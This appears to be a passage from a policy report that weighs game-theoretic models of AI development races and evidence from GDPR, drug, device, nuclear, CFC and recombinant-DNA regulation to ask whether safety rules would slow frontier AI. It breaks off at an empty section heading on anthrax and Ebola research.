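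A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. The drawback is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which with *n* equal teams happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

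*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five teams still run a 60% risk.

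A minimum safety standard works well in this model. If the government makes every team raise its safety by the same amount, each has the same chance of winning as before and the winner is less likely to cause a disaster, so no team is worse off. But the model leaves out time and investors, and no team can drop out, so someone always builds the AI. The model helps explain why competitors might want a rule that none would follow alone, but not whether the rule would slow them down.

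Information makes this race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams learn how able they are, the risk rises from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Later work often points the other way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. The first result is also a weaker argument against most disclosure rules, because they require safety plans and incident reports, which reveal less about who is ahead.

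Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gives up a fixed amount of progress for each bit of safety. In a more detailed model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More compute improves both, but better performance may also make a system harder to keep safe. The number *θ* measures how much harder. If safety research achieves *R* and the system performs at level *p*, its safety is *R* / *p*^*θ*.

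Suppose that quadrupling the compute for either purpose doubles what it achieves. A developer that quadruples both then doubles *R* and *p*. The system becomes twice as safe if *θ* = 0, stays equally safe if *θ* = 1, and becomes half as safe if *θ* = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that if developers are alike, making compute more expensive improves safety only when performance scales faster than safety, which in this example means *θ* is above 1. If *θ* is below 1, more expensive compute makes the world less safe, because developers cut back on safety research that would have more than offset the harm from their extra performance.

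A tax on compute could therefore help or hurt, and nobody knows *θ* for AGI. For self-driving cars, *θ* may be low or even negative, since people won't buy a car that crashes. Jensen and colleagues also cite evidence that helpful and harmless chatbots scale in similar ways. But a chatbot that refuses to insult people is much easier to check than a system that could deceive its testers.

Governments might instead subsidise the more careful developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer that takes safety slightly more seriously than its rival, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples,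 but did not prove that they always hold.

### When does regulating a race help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a rule would make the competitors themselves better off. In its model, developers advance through a series of rounds, earning a little in each and a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer advances *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

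In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets it *s* times sooner if they survive, which has probability 1 − *p*. Racing is better for the pair when (1 − *p*) × *s* is more than 1, that is, when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*.

However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If it meets one rival of each kind, it stands to win one and a half prizes in total, while a safe developer wins only half a prize. Developers in this model copy what has worked for others, so they move towards safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

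If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that most developers take precautions anyway, so a rule adds little. Below 33%, a rule that enforces precautions makes developers worse off, because they lose more from the delay than they would from the disasters. Between 33% and 78%, a rule helps, because developers all race although they would all be better off if everyone took precautions. This range widens with more competitors, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the careful ones.

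The advice is different for a long race, where the earnings in each round matter more than a distant prize. Developers may then be too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking.

But Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the competing developers earn. A disaster hurts only the developer that caused it or, in an extension, the others in the race, so the model leaves out harm to the public. A 5% chance of causing a pandemic would fall well below the 33% threshold, under which speed increases welfare in the model, but few people outside the company would accept that risk. The thresholds are therefore no guide to how much catastrophic risk a government should allow. The model is more useful for showing that a rule can be pointless when developers already have enough reason to be careful, and costly when the danger is small.

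### How much would a speed limit delay AGI?

None of these race models predicts how long a rule would delay development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds dates and compute to the race, using a model that Gan also applied in a companion paper on risk ceilings. Three companies race from an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, and they finish in 18 months.

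Research accelerates because the companies' compute doubles every six months and the AI systems become better researchers. By the end, the systems make ten times as much progress with the same amount of compute. But at any given level of capability, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research.

These assumptions give a formula for the arrival date. Getting from start to finish takes a fixed amount of research. What a company can do in a month is proportional to the square root of its research compute, so it doubles every year if the company keeps the same share for research. Adding up the months until the work is done gives

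*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)),

where *T* is the number of months and *x* is the percentage of compute used for research. At 50%, *T* is 18. Halving the share to 25% raises it only to 22.1 months. A slower company reaches each later stage at a time when it has more chips, so it makes up much of the lost ground.

The other half of the model concerns danger. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan writes it as

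hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The term *h* is the danger from having a model of a given capability in use, and *k* × speed is the danger from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both *h* and *k* change as the models improve. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

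Delay therefore lets the companies learn more about safety before they build each new system, but it also exposes people to each one for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the added knowledge outweighs the added exposure. This is partly because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when the second half of the climb in capability takes place, so extra time before then helps a lot.

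Companies in a race still have little reason to take that time. The cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period, is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the companies decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset getting their profits a month later. A company deciding alone would require a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. A catastrophe at one company would destroy the profits of all three, but each considers only its own loss. Each also wants to be first, since a year's lead multiplies its odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by about 2.5.

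Gan's main results show how much depends on who has to slow down.

| What happens | Compute for capabilities research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | about 16 | 53.6% |
| One company slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at its two rivals | about 20 for the rivals | 57% |
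| A common limit delays everyone by 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common limit sets the pace that is best for the companies together | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

With the strictest common limit, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 5.8%, and reaching AGI takes nearly four times as long. The chance falls to 4.1% if every company also spends 25% of its compute on safety. A 12-month delay is less than a quarter as long as the delay under the strictest limit, but achieves about two fifths of the reduction in risk.

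If one company alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by just 27% of what a common rule would achieve. This is why a voluntary promise to slow down would probably not last. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't limit speed.

In Gan's model, a safety standard and a speed limit have opposite effects on when AGI arrives. If companies must spend more on safety, each month of progress becomes less dangerous, and they respond by racing harder. AGI arrives slightly sooner than it would without the rule, but the risk still falls by 21 percentage points. The companies can do this only by giving up their customers, because they use 75% of their compute for research and the other 25% for safety. Gan leaves customers' payments out of the companies' profits,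 so losing customers doesn't reduce profits in the model. Real companies need that revenue and would probably keep some compute for customers.

Competition increases the danger here, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues in most cases. Going from two companies to four shortens development from almost 28 months to less than 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. If these models are right, a race with fewer companies is safer, whatever it does to prices. Regulation would therefore reduce the danger if it pushed small companies out, as its critics complain it does.

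Publishing all research has a similar effect to the common limit. If every company released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace that suits them as a group. This result requires complete and immediate publication, because a company that releases its work months late keeps a lead for those months. Foreign rivals can also read the published findings.

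### What would change Gan's results?

Nobody knows enough to justify such precise figures. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, and both are that group's judgments. The group also estimated that compulsory safety cases would reduce the risk to 40%, and Gan used this judgment to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, then chose how strongly the market rewards a lead so that the model would produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for being first would have to be for companies to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

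If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best common limit lowers it to 3.8%. That is still a large reduction, but it prevents a catastrophe in about 21 cases out of 100 instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of only 5% to 10%. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no reward for being first, however large or small, makes the companies settle on using half their compute for research, because they already use more than half to get profits sooner.

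Other assumptions reverse the conclusion. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only leave people exposed for longer, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development. Even with steady learning, delay would add danger if AI in use were equally dangerous at every level of capability and training stronger models added no further risk. The case for a speed limit therefore depends on safety research making real progress before the most dangerous systems arrive.

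The model is least useful for judging whether regulation would frighten investors away, because Gan assumes that the companies' compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the rule. Over 69 months it would grow nearly three thousandfold, even though the companies would be using almost none of it to build better models. Investors might pay for some of those chips to serve customers, but a strict limit on research would very likely affect how much they invest.

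These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that compute keeps growing. If it stayed at its initial level, the companies would need about 32 months instead of 18 at a 50% research share. At 0.06% they would need roughly 75 years, so a limit that causes a delay of about four years if investment continues would practically halt development if investment stopped. Gan's companies would presumably choose a less severe limit in that case, but the 0.06% limit might already be law.

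A pace of 69 months is best for the companies' combined profits, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes them out, but that doesn't make it the best pace for society. Gan leaves out the patients who would have to wait longer for a cure, which is a reason to go faster, and the people outside the companies whom a catastrophe would kill, which is a reason to go slower.

### Waiting to find out how dangerous AI is

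Delay helps the companies in Gan's model because it gives safety researchers time to make progress. It can also help by giving people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might have disastrous uses. In the model, some industries can't return to the old technology if the disaster happens. For example, a school system that depended on chatbots might struggle to give them up even after teachers discovered that pupils were learning less.

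As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with a 50% estimate that the technology is dangerous, and believe that a dangerous one would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. Their estimate should fall to 27% after ten years without a disaster and 12% after twenty. Each industry should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful one. The industries that could do the least damage should therefore adopt it first, and under reasonable assumptions adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

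A surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. Its capacity for harm grows with its usefulness, so being unable to stop using it is worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. This holds when the damage from a disaster is large. Early on, the technology's growing advantage over the old one must also not outweigh that damage.

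Without regulation, companies may adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax that reflected the danger in each industry would correct this. If the government can't set separate taxes, banning the technology from the most dangerous uses until people are more confident that it is safe may still help. Such a ban is much narrower than a limit on research. A developer could still train any system and sell it to accountants, but power station operators would have to wait to use it.

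Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology at the same rate however widely they use it, which strengthens the case for waiting. If people discover most problems only through use, keeping AI out of an industry also delays learning what would go wrong there, and a limited, reversible trial might teach them more. The argument also assumes that someone would survive a disaster to learn from it, which may not be true of AGI.

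The economist Charles Jones considers that case in *The AI Dilemma*. In the model, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether to use it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, and on whether wealth can improve a life only up to some limit.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose someone values their present life at 4 and extinction at 0. If no amount of wealth could make their life worth more than 5, they should refuse even unlimited wealth when the chance of extinction is above 20%, because an 80% chance of 5 is worth only 4. Now suppose instead that every doubling of their wealth adds 0.7, without limit. Becoming a hundred times richer would make their life worth about 8.7, and they should accept up to a 54% chance of extinction. So two governments that agree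 about how dangerous AGI is and how much growth it would bring could still disagree about whether to allow it.

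## What did safety and data rules do to innovation in other industries?

Governments have regulated medicines, medical devices and personal data for long enough that economists can study the effects through natural experiments, which frontier AI mostly lacks. These studies are better evidence of how actual rules work than any theoretical model, but some of the most quoted estimates shrank when researchers re-examined them. Most of the studies also cover companies much smaller than OpenAI and harms that a government can limit after they occur.

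### Europe's data protection law

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and to let people see and delete that data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is larger. Opponents of AI laws often cite GDPR because it is recent, applies to software, and left many companies unsure how to comply.

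*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement began, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, and by about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

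A relative fall can exaggerate the loss if some of the money moved into the comparison group. If Europe and America each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have lost 10% of its deals but would have 18% fewer than America (90 against 110). A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such movement probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The effects were largest in the first six months, and the data end after eleven months.

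American investors seem to have retreated furthest. The June draft of a follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American-led deals in the EU fell by 20.6%. Deals by European investors fell by 13.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. Start-ups bear the cost of complying whoever funds them, so the difference suggests that Americans had trouble judging from a distance whether a start-up complied. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that use a lot of data with industries that use less, which helps rule out a general European slump. It finds a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones.

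The evidence about apps is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. But GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so there were hardly any unaffected apps for comparison.

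Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing many apps from its store around the time GDPR took effect. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps after GDPR, but it had been shrinking at a similar pace before.

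Google's purge explains why existing apps disappeared better than it explains why fewer new ones appeared. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, and few apps that popular can have been junk. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. GDPR probably deprived people of some useful apps, but the figure of a third is too high to rely on.

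The most quoted estimate of GDPR's effect on profits has held up less well. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper on 61 countries, compared companies in industries that sold a lot to the EU with companies in industries that sold little there. It found that GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were hardly affected.

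The journal version by Frey and Presidente (2024) covers 31 countries, counts only sales to consumers, and leaves out European companies because the European economy affects them in many other ways. It finds no significant effect on profits across all the industries. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology companies with more exposure to European consumers, but sales did not fall, and the effect had faded by 2019. Frey and Presidente do not claim that GDPR definitely caused even this. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) still cite the 8% figure in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution.

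GDPR's costs fall mostly on small companies because many of them are fixed. The blog Silicon Continent compares the law to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford and a local bakery can't. A developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can also afford such fixed costs. GDPR is therefore some evidence that duties on every company that adapts a model would reduce the number of start-ups, but poor evidence that a similar burden would stop anyone from training frontier models.

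GDPR also relies heavily on fines after something has gone wrong. A fine would come too late if a model had already helped someone start a pandemic, so a law meant to prevent that would have to require precautions before the model's release, when they are more likely to cause delays.

### Rules that start at a certain size

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they must form a health and safety committee and fund a works council, which represents the staff, with at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Those companies might be unusual in other ways, so the paper also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below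 50 employees responded much less.

An invented example shows why. A company with 49 employees has an idea that would earn it €50,000 a year but require hiring two people. The duties that come with a 50th employee would cost €80,000 a year, so the company drops the idea. If the idea were worth €1 million, it would hire them. As in this example, Aghion and colleagues found in the patents that the rules discouraged small improvements but had no measurable effect on radical inventions.

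Using a model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Other studies of labour law disagree about which kind of innovation suffers. Griffith and Macartney, whom Aghion and colleagues cite, compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found that job protection reduced radical inventions but not small ones.

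Compute thresholds have a similar effect on AI developers, some of which have deliberately stayed just below one. A developer planning a training run ten times the threshold would probably go ahead. But the French rules only make it more expensive to be large, whereas an approval rule lets an official decide that an invention is too dangerous to sell.

### Drugs and medical devices

By the 1950s, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe. The agency had at most 180 days to reject a drug. Then thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe deformities in over 10,000 babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but Congress made the law stricter in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA no longer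 had a deadline for its decision, and it gained control over clinical trials.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs introduced each year with a new chemical formula. The average fell 61%, from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948–62, relating the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year for 1963–70, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

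The FDA and other critics replied that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that fall, but it rests on only 15 years of data, a weak basis for predicting the next eight years.

Comparing the United States with Britain is a better test, because a shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The law therefore probably caused much of the decline. However, some of the drugs missing from the American market were on sale in Britain, so the comparison partly measures delays in reaching American patients rather than a loss of invention.

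The stricter law also coincided with a steep rise in costs. According to figures cited in *Assessing the Impact of Field of Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing Agreements*, the average cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1973. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this history. A strict approval rule probably removed a large share of new drugs, a far bigger effect than anyone has found for the French rules. But companies kept developing drugs, and their record output came in the late 1950s, when the law already required safety approval and the FDA took about seven months on average to decide. The slump followed a later law that also required proof of effectiveness, which few people want to demand of AI developers. That law tightened safety testing too, so nobody can tell how much each change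 contributed to the slump.

Peltzman concluded that the amendments hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would, because the good drugs they lost were worth more than the money they saved on useless ones. The calculation left out any effect on drug safety, which Peltzman studied separately. For AGI, preventing a catastrophe would be the main purpose of an approval rule, so a calculation that left it out would be of little use. A regulator can also withdraw a harmful drug after the first injuries, but it may not get that chance with an AI system that copies itself or helps someone release a virus.

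Medical devices are a cleaner test because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types but not for similar ones. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied moderate-risk devices, such as soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from the strictest class of review to the middle one. Approval costs a company about $75 million on average in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one. After the move, patent filings and FDA submissions for these devices rose by 140–315% relative to those for similar devices, with the largest increases among small, inexperienced companies.

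The percentages are so large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft, Fiedler reports that patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly, but Fiedler called that evidence mixed and somewhat noisy, so Rogers may have missed a modest increase.

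Rogers also studied low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from its middle regulatory class to its least strict. Serious incidents became less common. Manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by arguing that the FDA had cleared the product, so they had more to fear from lawsuits. Most of the improvement came from large companies, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying the full damages.

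Lawsuits may therefore replace some official checks, but probably not for AGI, because a catastrophe could cost more than even the richest developer could pay. The FDA also relaxed its rules mainly for devices that people had used for years. Rogers warns that relaxing them earlier, while people are still learning how a device fails, can increase the risk. A new frontier model is more like a device at that early stage than a long-used one such as ventilator tubing.

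### Nuclear power

People who fear that regulation will halt AI often point to nuclear power. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and the cost of building one had risen severalfold by the 1980s. Regulators sometimes changed requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

Safety rules were only one cause of the cancelled orders and rising costs of American nuclear plants. Utilities began cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. In 2020, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues traced over half of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is there purely for safety, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and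 they attributed only part of that increase to safety regulations. But regulation may have raised the soft costs too, since inspections and paperwork take up supervisors' time.

American reactors don't provide a good natural experiment, because the same regulator oversaw all of them. A 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs fell over several decades in South Korea, which built similar plants repeatedly. That suggests a country can regulate reactors and still afford them. However, in 2012 South Korean officials discovered that suppliers had forged the safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from neglecting safety.

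Utilities could burn coal or gas and sell the same electricity, so a moderate increase in cost was enough to deter them from building reactors. AI developers expect AGI to earn far more than any existing product, and would probably tolerate a much larger increase. They can also retrain a model in months if the rules change, whereas a half-built reactor may stand idle for years. On the other hand, the nuclear industry got a warning from Three Mile Island with little harm to the public because the containment building kept in most of the radiation, and no one has built a reliable equivalent for AGI.

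### When strict rules prompt new inventions

In 1995, the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can prompt companies to innovate, and that the innovations sometimes repay the cost of complying. Their argument, now known as the Porter hypothesis, combines a modest claim that companies will invent ways to meet a rule with a bold claim that those inventions will leave them better off.

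The evidence from GDPR supports only the modest claim that regulation can encourage some innovation. Frey and Presidente found that after GDPR, technology companies took out more patents in fields related to the law, and companies that relied on European suppliers of digital services spent more on research, but their profits still fell.

The same thing happened within AI research. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) classified AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the methods needed. *Redirecting AI*, their 2025 VoxEU article, explains that companies more exposed to the European market shifted towards methods that need less data. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened the position of established companies.

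The Montreal Protocol of 1987 steered research more successfully. It first required industrial countries to halve their production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments later agreed to end production. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but dropped the work around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely and nobody would pay extra for them. After the treaty, DuPont and its competitors brought substitutes to market within a few years. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found a large increase after 1987 in patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes, compared with those about other air pollutants.

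As with frontier AI, a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped governments enforce the ban. But a refrigerator needs a gas with certain physical properties, and chemists had good reason to think other gases would work. An AI developer who had to give up one kind of system would need a safer kind that did the same work, and nobody knows whether one exists. The first substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. Governments had time to correct that mistake because the damage built up over decades.

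Aviation is another common example. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation is the foundation of innovation, and notes that the chance of a fatal crash per departure in North America was 1 in 25,000 in 1959. It is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. Air travel grew enormously over the same period, so approval rules didn't stop it. But engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to prevent crashes. Without an unregulated airline industry for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the safety gain came from regulation. Regulators also learned a great deal by investigating accidents, which is not an acceptable way to learn about the worst AI risks.

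### Does uncertainty deter investors more than the rules themselves?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that regulatory uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the rules are or how officials will enforce them, harms innovation far more than regulation itself does. This is plausible in theory because a company that can't recover its money after investing may prefer to wait until the rules are clearer.

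Suppose a project costs $100 million and will bring in $150 million. A rule known to cost $30 million leaves a profit of $20 million, so the company goes ahead. Now suppose the government will decide next year, with equal probability, between a rule that costs $60 million and no rule at all. The average cost is still $30 million, and investing now still yields $20 million on average. But if the company waits, it can drop the project if the rule passes and earn $50 million if it doesn't. That averages $25 million, so the company waits.

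However, clarity alone would not be enough for the project to go ahead. If the government announced today that it would impose the $60 million rule, the company would never invest. The French rules are a real example, because every employer knows what happens at 50 employees and the rules still discourage innovation.

Ariel Stern's study of medical devices, which Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen summarise, offers some of the best evidence for their claim. The first company to introduce a new type of device spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the companies that follow it. A new type of device may need more checking, but the delay shrinks when the FDA publishes objective guidance on what it wants to see, which suggests that uncertainty about its requirements caused some of the delay.

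The effects of GDPR are harder to interpret because it brought costs and uncertainty at the same time. *AI at Risk in the EU*, an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, blames the contradictory ways member states have interpreted and implemented the law more than the law itself. The behaviour of American investors fits that view, but the timing of the fall in investment fits it less well. If doubt about the new rules had been the main deterrent, investment should have dropped after the EU adopted them in 2016, when no one knew how officials would apply them. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects in those two years than after enforcement began in 2018, although deals in consumer start-ups did fall early. But some of the doubt arose only in 2018, when large platforms such as Google and Facebook announced how they would comply and smaller companies had to adapt.

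None of these studies measures the effects of uncertainty and strictness separately and compares them. Some of the other research that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite concerns monetary policy, which is very different from product safety. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that uncertainty itself does harm and that clear guidance can reduce it.

Uncertainty may deter AI developers less than other companies, because they are in a race. If the company in the example would lose $20 million of revenue to a faster rival by waiting a year, waiting would be worth only $15 million on average, and the company would invest at once. A start-up's backers have less reason to hurry, because they can put their money into something else.

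Clear guidance is also hardest to write for new kinds of products, where it would help most. The FDA can tell the second manufacturer of a device what to test because it has already examined the first manufacturer's version. A regulator that committed to a fixed list of tests before anyone had built an AGI would give investors certainty, but it might leave out the most important test.

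## What happened to science when research itself was restricted for safety?

Approval rules for drugs and devices apply to products that already exist. Scientists and governments have sometimes intervened earlier and restricted the research itself, as a speed limit or a moratorium on AI would. Four well-documented American cases from biology concern recombinant DNA, anthrax and Ebola, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and stem cells from human embryos.

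### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first safety conference in 1973 to Mertz's plan. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, soon helped to copy frog genes in bacteria, making it clear that many laboratories would be able to do such work.

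In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had discussed them. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as creating self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as combining self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones. The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied.

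The meeting took place seven months later, from 24 to 27 February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. It replaced most of the pause with two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out. Scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Low-risk experiments could therefore resume in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

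The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few experiments. Researchers could only partly escape the rules by moving to Europe, because governments there were adopting similar ones. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European scientific advisers left each country to choose between the American guidelines and a British set.

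The guidelines did slow some important work. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene needed a laboratory with the strictest containment and could not get one in the United States. The team flew to a British military site, but contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines were more lenient on synthetic genes, and that summer they got bacteria to make human insulin.

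NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed no special containment. Scientists had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut, and that mice rarely became infected when exposed to bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA. American regulators approved Genentech's insulin in 1982, and gene cloning became routine worldwide. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and then passed its own safety law, yet the city still became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

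This is the favourite example of people who think a pause need not do lasting damage, and it supports them. But there was no unrestricted country to compare with, so nobody knows how much sooner insulin or other products might have arrived without the restrictions. The danger also turned out to be small and fairly easy to test. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have had good reason to keep the strict rules, and the field might have grown much more slowly.

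### Anthrax and Ebola

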